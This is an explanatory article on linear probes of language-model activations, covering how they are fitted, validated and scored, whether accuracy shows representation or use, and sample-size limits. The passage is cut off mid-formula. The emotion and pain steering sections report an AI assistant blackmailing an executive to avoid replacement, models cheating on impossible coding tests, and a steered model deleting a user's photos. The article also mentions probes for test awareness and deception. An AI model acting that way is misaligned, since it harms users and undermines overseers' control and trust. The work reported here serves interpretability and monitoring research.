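# Held-out accuracy of linear probes and what it shows about a model's internal representations

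## Linear probes and held-out accuracy

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that text. Training the probe does not change the network. The probe's held-out accuracy is the share of its predictions that are correct on texts it was not trained on. Researchers take high held-out accuracy as evidence that the network's internal state carries information about the property, and often as evidence for stronger claims.

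A language model splits a text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is thousands of numbers long in most current models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activations as rich in information about a model's computations but opaque to a human reader. A linear probe avoids this problem by testing only whether one weighted sum of the numbers tracks one label that the researcher already has.

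Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many locations. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on validation images fell from 0.99 at the raw input to 0.31 at the last block, with one small rise along the way. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to earlier language research, citing two 2015 studies by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues. These studies predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word).

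Probes are "among the most widely used tools" for analysing a network's representations, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls them a workhorse, and cites the probe Anthropic used to assess whether its model Claude Mythos recognised that it was in a test. Probes are also used in products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind used the findings to deploy such probes in the public versions of Gemini. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) lists other uses, including detecting deception and flagging high-stakes conversations. Probes are attractive because they need little extra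 compute, since the model computes the activations anyway. Demand may well grow. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes the need for monitors that directly inspect activations more urgent.

### From labelled texts to a fitted probe

Suppose a researcher has 200 short statements, 100 true and 100 false, all of the form "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The researcher wants to know whether a linear probe can tell the true statements from the false ones using a model's activations at one layer, each of which is a list of 4,096 numbers. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used larger datasets of this kind in *The Geometry of Truth*, and their choices are a good guide to the steps.

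The first choice is which token position and layer to probe. A ten-token statement in a 40-layer model yields 400 activations, and most of them are poor candidates. At the word "The", for example, the model has not yet processed the rest of the sentence. Marks and Tegmark narrowed the options by experiment. They ran a model on a true statement, copied single activations from that run into a run on a false one, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Activations at the end of the statement and over its closing punctuation had a marked effect, and for LLaMA-2-13B they chose the full stop at layer 15. When they used the last word instead, the main directions of variation sometimes reflected the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

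Other studies combine several tokens or layers. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe computes a score at every token and averages the scores. In a long prompt, averaging can dilute the signal from a short harmful passage, so one of the non-linear designs they propose keeps only the highest-scoring tokens. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) averages activations over tokens and gives its probe three layers from each of four passes through the model, 24,576 numbers in all. A probe result therefore always concerns a particular location or a stated combination of locations. In the 200-statement example, the location is the full stop at one layer.

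The labels for city statements come from a gazetteer. Real labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts that safety monitors target, and according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), developers almost always have another language model write the training examples.

The researcher then runs the model once on each statement and saves the activation at the chosen spot. This gives a table with 200 rows and 4,096 columns, plus a column of labels, and the model is no longer needed. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* reports that the small numerical differences that arise when the same model runs at another batch size or precision don't harm probes on prompts. The remaining step is to find 4,096 weights, one per column, that turn a row into a good prediction.

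### Three ways to choose the weights

Write $x$ for an activation, $w$ for the vector of weights and $b$ for a single added constant. A logistic probe turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{true}\mid x)=\sigma(w^\top x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With labels $y_i=1$ for true and $0$ for false, and $p_i$ for the probability the probe gives statement $i$, fitting means minimising

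$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The last term is regularisation, which penalises large weights, here through the sum of their squares (the ridge or L2 penalty). The researcher sets its strength, $\lambda$, by hand or by trying several values.

When the label is a quantity, a ridge regression probe takes over. Suppose the researcher also wants to predict the population of the city in each statement, on a logarithmic scale. The prediction is $\hat y=w^\top x+b$, and the weights minimise

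$$\sum_i (y_i-w^\top x_i-b)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Once the mean is subtracted from each column of the activation table $X$ and from the labels $y$, the solution has a closed form, $w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. When $X$ has fewer rows than columns, $X^\top X$ has no inverse, so there would be no unique solution without the penalty $\lambda$.

The third method needs no optimisation at all. A difference-of-class-means probe averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

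$$w=\mu^+-\mu^-$$

The score of a new statement is $w^\top x$, and a natural threshold lies halfway between the scores of the two means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states that the difference of means depends only on the two class centres, whereas logistic regression finds its direction by optimising a classification objective over all the training activations, and can separate the classes better when their means are a poor guide.

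The direction that best separates true from false statements can differ from the direction that represents truth. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which an unrelated feature also varies in the data, along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference, which improves classification but moves the probe away from the truth direction. The difference of means still gives the truth direction. To classify test statements drawn from the same source as the training statements, they add the tilt as a separate correction, $w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+-\mu^-)$, where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the class means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within the classes. They prove that this is the logistic direction when data are unlimited and both classes have the same covariance. With a couple of hundred statements and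 4,096 columns, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so the correction needs its own regularisation or a substitute for the inverse.

### Keeping test examples apart

A probe's accuracy on its training statements doesn't show that the model represents the property being probed. With thousands of weights and only a hundred or so statements, a lightly penalised logistic probe can classify every training statement correctly even if the labels are random, because in so many dimensions a hyperplane can separate so few points under almost any labelling. Alain and Bengio considered the validation loss more meaningful to monitor, though they acknowledged that it might not always be easy to track.

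The usual remedy is to split the data before fitting anything. Of the 200 statements, 120 might go to a training set, used to fit the weights, and 40 to a validation set. The researcher fits one probe for each candidate value of $\lambda$, perhaps at several layers too, and keeps the one that scores highest on the validation set. That score tends to overstate the probe's accuracy on new statements, because the researcher chose the probe for scoring well. The last 40 statements, the test set, are not used until every choice is final, and the score on them is the one to report.

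Many studies split their data into only two parts, one for training and one for testing. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset and, when they test on the same dataset, use the other 20%. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses a 90/10 split. Two parts are enough as long as nobody tunes anything on the second. Kramár and colleagues separate their data more strictly than most. They use validation data to choose the score above which a probe raises an alarm, share no prompts between the parts, and draw all their test sets from different kinds of traffic than the training and validation data. For instance, long-context attacks appear only in the test sets.

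Setting aside 40 of only 200 statements leaves a fifth less data for training, and a score from 40 is coarse because each mistake lowers it by 2.5 percentage points. Five-fold cross-validation uses the data more fully. The researcher divides the 200 statements into five folds of 40, trains a probe on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each fold has been the test set once. Each statement then receives one prediction, from a probe that wasn't trained on it, so the accuracy rests on 200 predictions instead of 40. However, this accuracy is an average over five slightly different probes, each trained on 160 statements, and not the accuracy of any one probe.

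Cross-validation can also replace the validation set for choosing $\lambda$. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* does this, and keeps all the answers to one question in the same fold so that near-duplicates do not end up on both sides of a split. But a fold used to choose $\lambda$ can no longer give an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Getting one requires either a separate test set or nested cross-validation, which repeats the choice of $\lambda$ inside each training part.

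### Accuracy, AUROC and R squared

If the probe labels 36 of the 40 test statements correctly, its accuracy is 90%. This figure depends on a threshold, normally a probability of 0.5, but not on how far each score lies from it, so a true statement scored at 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.99. Accuracy also doesn't account for the mix of labels. In a test set with 36 true statements and four false ones, a probe that answers "true" every time also scores 90%. Finally, accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, but a company monitoring live traffic needs to weight them differently. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted error in which false alarms on harmless requests count most heavily.

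AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 20 true and 20 false test statements, there are 400 true-false pairs, and if the true statement scores higher in 380 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), probes that predict whether a model's final answer will be correct reach an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the model's written reasoning, on a test split not used to choose settings.

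AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be perfect even when a probe's classifications are no better than chance. If all 40 statements score above the 0.5 threshold, with every true one above every false one, the AUROC is 1 but the accuracy is 50%. A new threshold would fix this, but it has to be chosen using data other than the test set. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, so it can hide poor performance at the strict thresholds a monitor needs to keep false alarms rare.

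For the population probe neither measure fits, and the standard one is held-out R squared:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Both sums run over the test examples, and $\bar y$ is their mean label. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the mean every time. On held-out data R squared can be negative, and for an overfitted probe it often is. It measures the size of the errors relative to the spread of the labels, not their absolute size. A mean squared error of 0.2 gives an R squared of 0.6 if the labels have a variance of 0.5, but only 0.2 if the researcher tests the same probe on cities of more similar size, with a variance of 0.25. Unlike AUROC, R squared drops if the probe gets the scale wrong, even if it ranks every city correctly.

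### Decodable, represented, used

Say the probe does well on all counts. Researchers then tend to make one of three claims, often in words that blur them together.

The most modest claim is that truth is decodable, meaning that a specified kind of probe can predict the label from activations at a specified place in the model, on held-out examples of a specified kind. This requires the activations both to contain the information and to hold it in a form the probe can use. Alain and Bengio point out that a layer can never contain more information about the input than the layer it is computed from, but their probes did better the deeper they went. The later layers had rearranged the information so that a linear classifier could use it.

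A stronger claim is that the model represents truth, meaning that something in its internal state stands for truth itself and not just for a property that correlates with truth in these 200 statements. One such property is how probable the text is. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so a probe could do well by tracking plausibility alone. In the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in France"), the correlation is −0.63, so a probe that tracked plausibility would fail. Even if plausibility is ruled out, Marks and Tegmark say, their simple statements cannot separate truth from closely related properties such as being commonly believed.

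The third claim is that the model uses the information, so that its output would change if the information did. Held-out accuracy does not measure this because, as Belinkov notes, the probe is trained separately, without regard to the model's own task. Testing the claim requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the model's activations on false statements about Spanish vocabulary. They measured how far this moved the model towards calling the statements true, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the confidence it shows for true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic probe's direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a wider gap, in which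 mechanistic methods could not correct a model's errors despite its near-perfect internal representations.

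## What a successful probe is taken to show

Researchers disagree about whether high held-out accuracy shows only that information can be decoded from a model, or also that the model represents or uses it. Some treat decoding that generalises to new items as evidence of representation. Others count only the accuracy above that of a suitable control, and others want proof that the model uses the information. People who build monitors can often skip the question because they only need the probe to predict well. Many papers draw on more than one of these positions.

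### Decoding that generalises is evidence of representation

Suppose a linear probe learns its weights from tens of thousands of places and then accurately locates thousands of others. The probe only computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, which cannot work out where a place is, so the activations must already track location. Nobody trained the model to output coordinates. On this view, the best explanation of the probe's accuracy is that the model represents location, and the evidence is stronger when the test items are less like the training items.

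Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, argue from probe accuracy that language models represent locations and dates. They ran names through the Llama-2 models, saved the activation at each name's last token, and fitted ridge regressions to predict latitude and longitude or a date. The names included 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures from the past 3,000 years. Held-out R squared was high for most of their datasets and rose with model size. It barely improved when they replaced the linear probe with a small neural network.

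They also raise the worry that a model might just have a separate feature for each country, indicating whether a place is in it. A probe could add up those features, weighting each by its country's latitude, and so put every city at the centre of its country. The probe would then have learned the map itself, from a model that represents only country membership. To test this, they trained probes with one whole country left out and then predicted the locations of places in it. They did the same for states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years. They scored each prediction by the share of other items whose predictions were closer to the true answer, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. The table gives the results for the largest model, Llama-2-70B.

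| Dataset | Held-out R squared | Error, ordinary split | Group left out | Error, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places, world | 0.91 | 0.071 | Country | 0.164 |
| Places, United States | 0.86 | 0.121 | State | 0.188 |
| Places, New York City | 0.36 | 0.262 | Borough | 0.433 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 0.84 | 0.115 | Century | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 0.89 | 0.105 | Decade | 0.122 |
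| News headlines, publication date | 0.75 | 0.182 | Year | 0.200 |

Leaving a country out of the probe's training data more than doubled the error, though the error stayed well below random. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has real spatial features and that the probe memorises the conversion to human coordinates. They grant that a hierarchy of membership features that ignores national borders could give the same result.

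"Language Models Represent Space and Time" tests whether the model uses what the probe finds by looking for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Fixing one such "time neuron" in the 7B model at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, a film and a book came out. Switching off a "space neuron" made the model's predictions worse, most of all in places such as the last word of "one of the oldest cities in Europe". These demonstrations are small, but they show effects on the model's own behaviour rather than the probe's.

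In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, 12 for each emotion on each of 100 topics. To build a difference-of-means probe for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

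Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their emotion probes generalise to text quite different from their training data. The probes scored high on passages expressing the right emotion in large collections of documents, and on prompts that imply an emotion without naming it. In one test, a user says they have taken some Tylenol and feel great, and the "terrified" score in the later layers is higher when the dose is 8,000 mg than when it is 1,000 mg. Vocabulary is a poor explanation for this difference, because almost nothing in the prompt changes except the number. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that each probe direction encodes the broad concept of an emotion.

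Sofroniew and colleagues then tested the directions by steering, that is, adding them to the model's activations. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model used blackmail 22% of the time. Modest steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and the same amount of steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. On coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% under strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% under strong steering towards it. They call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that the patterns don't show whether the model has subjective experience.

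In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) apply a similar method to pain in 25 open-weight models. Their main dataset has 200 sentences, each followed by "I feel:". Half describe pain in a wide sense that includes grief, humiliation and repeated failure. The other half are controls, most of which share one property with pain, such as fear, anger or a harmless bodily sensation. The difference between the average activations for the two halves separates held-out pain sentences from controls with an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the model. For sentences that follow a stricter template, the range is 0.85 to 0.94.

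The evidence that this direction is specific to pain is weaker. Its cosine similarity with the direction for negative emotion is only 0.21, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But the method subtracts the controls, which include the negative-emotion sentences, and this lowers the similarity. When Tagliabue and colleagues built both directions against neutral sentences instead, the similarity rose to 0.77. They conclude that pain shares a large component with other unpleasant states and has a smaller one of its own.

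They also tested the pain direction on 420 short conversations. The average score was +0.43 standard deviations when a user was hostile to the model or put pressure on it, −0.35 in neutral conversations, and −0.60 when the user was the one suffering. Scores for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern. When they steered all 25 models along the pain direction during bland sentences, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, the models produced statements of distress and then of worthlessness. They also gave a fine-tuned 32B model a choice between a button that deletes the user's photos and one that does nothing. The model chose to delete the photos 75% of the time with pain steering, 13% with steering of the same size in a random direction, and never without steering.

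The main reply to this argument is that new items from the same source are a weak test, because anything that correlates with the concept in the training data will usually correlate with it in the test data too. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, trained a logistic probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character in a dialogue was feeling, including emotions the character hid or never expressed. Held-out accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% across the kinds of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for chance. They didn't trust the probe, because when they ran it over ordinary documents, even the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content. They suspect that it had fitted quirks of the training data.

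A different objection concerns the word "emotion". *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings on Claude with what emotions do in animals and people. Affective neuroscience finds variable neural signatures for human emotions, which fits badly with one consistent direction per emotion. The article adds that steering changed the model's output without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that define emotion in biological systems. These points challenge the inference from "the model has a concept of desperation" to "the model has something that works like desperation", but not the decoding result itself.

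### Only the excess over a control counts

Suppose a probe scores 90% where chance is 50%, and a much simpler system scores 85% on the same texts. Most of the probe's gain over chance is then not evidence of anything special about the model. On this view, a score means little until it is compared with the accuracy that the probe itself, the network's architecture or the wording of the texts could produce without the supposed representation.

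Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe could succeed by memorising. They gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can only succeed on this control task by memorising, so they proposed reporting selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probing and other methods can give plausible results even on networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent brain activity in a dead fish. The paper argues that researchers should test each finding against an explicit alternative explanation.

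*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) argues that word associations in the training text can explain probe results, particularly in studies of place, time, emotion and pain. Writers describe places in the same region with similar words for language, culture and weather, and they describe people from the same century in the vocabulary of that century. A story about grief shares words with other stories about grief even if "grief" never appears. A model trained to predict words will therefore give similar activations to neighbouring places and to similar feelings. A probe can use this similarity even if the model has built no map and has no inner state. Static word embeddings capture such associations without processing the text, and they recover roughly half of the variance in coordinates and year of death. Barenholtz wants every decoding result reported next to this baseline,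 along with an account of whether the model's advantage comes from a sharper version of the same associations or from a different kind of structure.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, put much the same demand in mathematical form. Let $x$ be the input. The first part of the network computes activations $z=f_1(x)$, and the rest computes the output $f_2(z)$. A probe $g$ reads some property of the world from $z$. Li and colleagues say that the network has *learned* its model of that property only if no comparably simple function $h$ gets it straight from the input:

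$$h(x)=g(f_1(x))\quad\text{for no simple } h$$

If such an $h$ exists, the property was already easy to read from the data, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network learned it. They add a matching condition for the output, calling a model of the world *emergent* only if no simple function can recover it from $f_2(z)$. This excludes cases like a network trained to rate the sentiment of reviews, which will contain information about sentiment because its output requires it. They say it would take more work to show that the spatial model in Gurnee and Tegmark's result is learned, because word co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear map.

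Defenders of the original studies can answer that a baseline's success is not evidence that the model lacks the information. Barenholtz agrees, and claims only that decoding accuracy cannot settle the question. The baseline also has an advantage in Barenholtz's best results, which come from vectors for Wikipedia articles. Those articles already separate one Paris from another, whereas a language model has to work out from the text which Paris is meant.

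The excess of a probe's accuracy over a word-vector baseline is also hard to interpret. A network cannot add information about its input, so the comparison measures how easy the information is to read, and the result depends on how rich a baseline the researcher picks. Comparing whole patterns of results may be more informative than subtracting one score from another. Tagliabue and colleagues compared patterns this way and found that word vectors separate pain sentences from controls fairly well but do not reproduce the large gap between hostility to the model and suffering in the user.

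### A representation has to be used

Many things carry information without representing anything. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists understand representation, gives the example of green leaves, which carry information about past sunlight. In the loosest sense, common in machine learning, any internal state that depends on something represents it. A stricter sense requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that the rest of the system could use. The paper places linear decoding under this stricter sense, since a linear probe assumes both a relevant label and a usable format. The strictest sense requires that the system actually uses the state.

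One argument that representation requires more than carrying information is that representations can be wrong. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual system seems to misrepresent where the object is. Yet it carries as much information as before, and a decoder trained on its activity would do just as well. An account based only on information cannot explain the mistake, which appears in how the person uses that information.

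Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) made a parallel argument about brain imaging in *Decoding the Brain*. They rejected what they called the "decoder's dictum". This is the assumption, often made by neuroscientists, that if a classifier can decode something from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. A classifier can use any difference between patterns, including differences that no other part of the brain picks up. They wanted researchers to link decoding to behaviour, for example by showing that people are quicker to tell two categories apart when the pattern lies farther from the classifier's boundary between them.

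*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) showed that probes can decode properties that a language model has no use for in its task. The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using training sets in which a grammatical property, such as the tense of the verb, was the same in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still decode the property from the trained networks. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. In a set of artificial tasks, the networks even encoded properties that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

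In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the direction it used from the activations of the language model BERT, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. They then compared how much this worsened BERT's ability to fill in missing words with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much BERT depended on that property.

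Li and colleagues show why this should not surprise anyone. Imagine activations with two separate parts, where the first contains a perfect model of the world and the rest of the network reads only the second. Probes would succeed and the information would have no effect. They therefore call a world model *causal* only if it predicts some aspect of the output, even when someone intervenes on it. If $a$ picks out that aspect, there must be a function $\varphi$ such that

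$$a(f_2(z))=\varphi(g(z))$$

In one example, a network trained on Amazon reviews had a neuron that tracked sentiment. The researchers who found the neuron could make the network write negative or positive text by fixing the neuron at different values. The neuron largely determines the sentiment of the text, though not each next character.

A common response is that whether a model uses a piece of information depends on the task. A model doesn't need the latitude of Paris to answer a question about cooking, but it would be strange to say that it has stopped representing that latitude. Elazar and colleagues tested one task, and information that makes no difference there might matter in another. Baker and colleagues think that different senses of "represent" suit different research projects, and they don't treat the strictest sense as the correct one.

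Interventions are also hard to interpret in practice, as the pain study shows. Tagliabue and colleagues read the pain direction best at a layer where adding it was too late to have any effect, so they added it at an earlier one. At half their chosen strength most choices hardly changed, and at one and a half times that strength the choices depended on which button came first. When they asked the steered 32B model which button was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts. It pressed a free "relieves your pain" button 56% of the time, against 86% for the unsteered model. The direction clearly affects behaviour, and its effects differ from those of fear or of most random directions. But it is much less clear that the model uses it *as pain*, and removing it made no visible difference in 24 of the 25 models. The emotion results are easier to interpret,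 because pushes towards "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects of the kind one would expect in a person.

### A probe is a predictor

It makes sense to judge many probes as we judge smoke alarms, by how well they detect something, without asking what they represent. Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes for Gemini are an example. If such a probe works by picking up the vocabulary of attackers, it still catches attackers. It also doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. A baseline is still useful, but for a different reason: a company needs to know whether a cheap text classifier would work as well.

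This position avoids most of the arguments above and seems right for a fixed stream of traffic, but traffic changes, and attackers change their wording on purpose. An idea of what the probe responds to is then the best guide to when it will fail. Suppose a company wanted to flag users in pain and chose the pain direction because of its held-out AUROC of 0.91 or more. Tagliabue and colleagues found that conversations in which a user has a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone scored −1.43 on that direction, the lowest of the 21 kinds of conversation they tried and below casual chat. This was not apparent from the original test sentences. The low score makes some sense if the direction tracks the state of whoever is about to speak, which in these conversations is the model. A company could also discover the problem by testing on every kind of traffic it expects, as Kramár and colleagues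 try to do, but this would miss problems with traffic it didn't expect.

### Where the views part

Tagliabue and colleagues built their direction from 200 sentences, while Gurnee and Tegmark had tens of thousands of names. The amount of data needed depends on the claim. A small sample is enough to show that something is decodable if the held-out score is clearly above chance. Supporting a claim that the model lacks a concept takes much more data, because a probe can fail simply from having too few examples. If a monitor may raise only one false alarm in 10,000 harmless requests, testing it requires enough harmless requests to measure that rate.

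Researchers do not agree on what to hold out. Testing on new cities is enough to support the claim only that a city's location can be read from the model's activations. The claim that the model contains a map requires holding out whole countries, and a probe meant for use as a monitor should be tested on whole kinds of traffic that were left out of its training data. The choice of baseline raises a similar problem. Comparisons with shuffled labels, arbitrary labels, static word vectors and random networks each rule out a different explanation, and a probe can beat one baseline and do worse than another.

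The views also differ on what a failed probe shows. If decoding is evidence of representation, failure to decode can be taken as evidence of absence. On the predictor view, it shows only that this particular probe predicts poorly. When Sofroniew and colleagues failed to find a lasting emotional state for each character, they left open the possibility that the model has one. They suggested that it might be stored in a non-linear form, or in parts of the model's attention mechanism that are used only when needed.

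Finally, it is unclear how far rules from the study of people apply to neural networks. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein's argument carries over easily because it concerns classifiers, not brains. Rules about sample size and measurement error carry over less easily, because psychologists developed them for people, who give different answers on different days, whereas a network run twice on the same text gives almost exactly the same activations. But a classifier can overfit data from either a network or a brain scan.

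## Sample size and regularisation

A probe with thousands of weights can fit even random labels on a few hundred training examples, yet many such probes predict new examples well. Their held-out accuracy depends on the number of training examples, how the activations vary, and the ridge penalty.

### Why a probe can fit any labels

Three points in a plane that do not lie on one line can be labelled true or false in eight ways, and for each of them a straight line can separate the true points from the false ones. Four points have 16 labellings, and a line can separate at most 14 of them. If the points are the corners of a square, the two it cannot separate are those in which opposite corners share a label and neighbouring corners differ.

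The information theorist Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. It assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment, such as three points on one line in a plane. Write $C(n,d)$ for the number of labellings of $n$ such points in $d$ dimensions that a hyperplane can separate. Cover's argument, which *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) goes through, adds one point at a time. For some labellings of the first $n$ points, a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point. A tiny nudge then puts that point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Every other labelling extends in only one. Making the hyperplane pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(n,d-1)$ labellings of the first kind, and

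$$C(n+1,d)=C(n,d)+C(n,d-1)$$

A single point has two labellings. Starting from there, the recursion leads to the formula in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013):

$$C(n,d)=2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

If $n$ is at most $d+1$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^{n-1}$, so the count is $2^n$, the number of possible labellings. In 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can therefore separate up to 4,097 points under any labelling. The share of separable labellings is still above 99.99% at 7,800 points, but it falls to one half at 8,194 and below one in 100,000 at 8,600. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes this drop as a step at about twice the number of dimensions.

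The earlier example has 200 statements, far fewer than 4,097. If a researcher labelled them by coin toss, a lightly penalised logistic probe would still reach 100% training accuracy, as it would with the real labels. Its expected accuracy on new statements also labelled by coin toss would be 50%, because the activations contain no information about the tosses.

Perfect separation is much stronger evidence that two groups differ when the classifier has few features. *Statistical Verification of Linear Classifiers* (Zhiyanov, Shklyaev and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that predict breast cancer recurrence from the activity of two genes. By its bound, if two groups of 10 patients come from the same normal distribution, the chance that a line separates them is at most about 1 in 6,500. With 4,096 features, a hyperplane would separate two groups of that size with probability 1.

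Real activations are not always in general position. At a model's input layer, for example, every full stop has the same embedding, so a probe applied to that embedding gives every statement the same output. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that points with special alignments have fewer separable labellings, though the exact number is hard to work out.

Probing data are usually linearly separable. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers with a very weak penalty to the training data of six datasets, at 28 layers each, and reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. They call this a diagnostic, not a certificate, because some of the fits did not converge. That doubt mostly affects the other 16 cases, because a hyperplane that makes no errors separates the data whether or not the fit converged.

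### How accuracy grows with the number of examples

A simple model shows how the number of examples affects held-out accuracy. Suppose the activation of a true statement is a fixed vector $\mu$ plus noise, and the activation of a false statement is $-\mu$ plus noise, where the noise is independent and standard normal in each of $d$ coordinates. A researcher who knew $\mu$ would use it as the weight vector. The score $\mu^\top x$ would then have a mean of $\pm|\mu|^2$ and a standard deviation of $|\mu|$, so the accuracy would be $\Phi(|\mu|)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For $|\mu|=2$ this is 97.7%, and no classifier can do better.

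In practice the researcher has to estimate $\mu$ from $n$ examples, half of them true. Half the difference between the class means is

$$w=\mu+e$$

where each coordinate of the error $e$ has variance $1/n$. Each of these errors is small, but there are $d$ of them, and their squares add up to about $d/n$. On a new true statement, the score $w^\top x$ still has a mean of about $|\mu|^2$, because the errors largely cancel when they multiply $\mu$. Its standard deviation is the length of $w$, which has grown from $|\mu|$ to about $\sqrt{|\mu|^2+d/n}$. The held-out accuracy is therefore

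$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\mu|^2}{\sqrt{|\mu|^2+d/n}}\right)$$

The table shows this for $|\mu|=2$ and $d=4{,}096$. The last column gives the cosine similarity between two probes trained on separate samples of the same size.

| Training examples | Held-out accuracy | AUROC | Cosine with $\mu$ | Cosine between two probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 0.801 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 79% | 0.874 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
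| 1,000 | 92% | 0.977 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 97% | 0.996 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

As the number of training examples grows, a probe's accuracy recovers sooner than its direction does. Two probes trained on separate sets of 100 examples would each reach about 72% accuracy, but their directions would be almost at right angles. Steering a model with a probe's direction, or comparing that direction with another concept's, therefore requires far more data than making good predictions.

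The mean difference is computed without optimisation, but it can fit random labels too. If $\mu$ is zero and $n$ is 200, almost every training example is classified correctly, because its own noise is included in its class mean. Accuracy on new examples is $\Phi(0)$, or 50%.

This model is too pessimistic about most real activations, because it has the same amount of noise in all 4,096 directions. In a real network, activations vary a great deal in some directions and very little in most. If the noise has covariance $\Sigma$, the formula becomes

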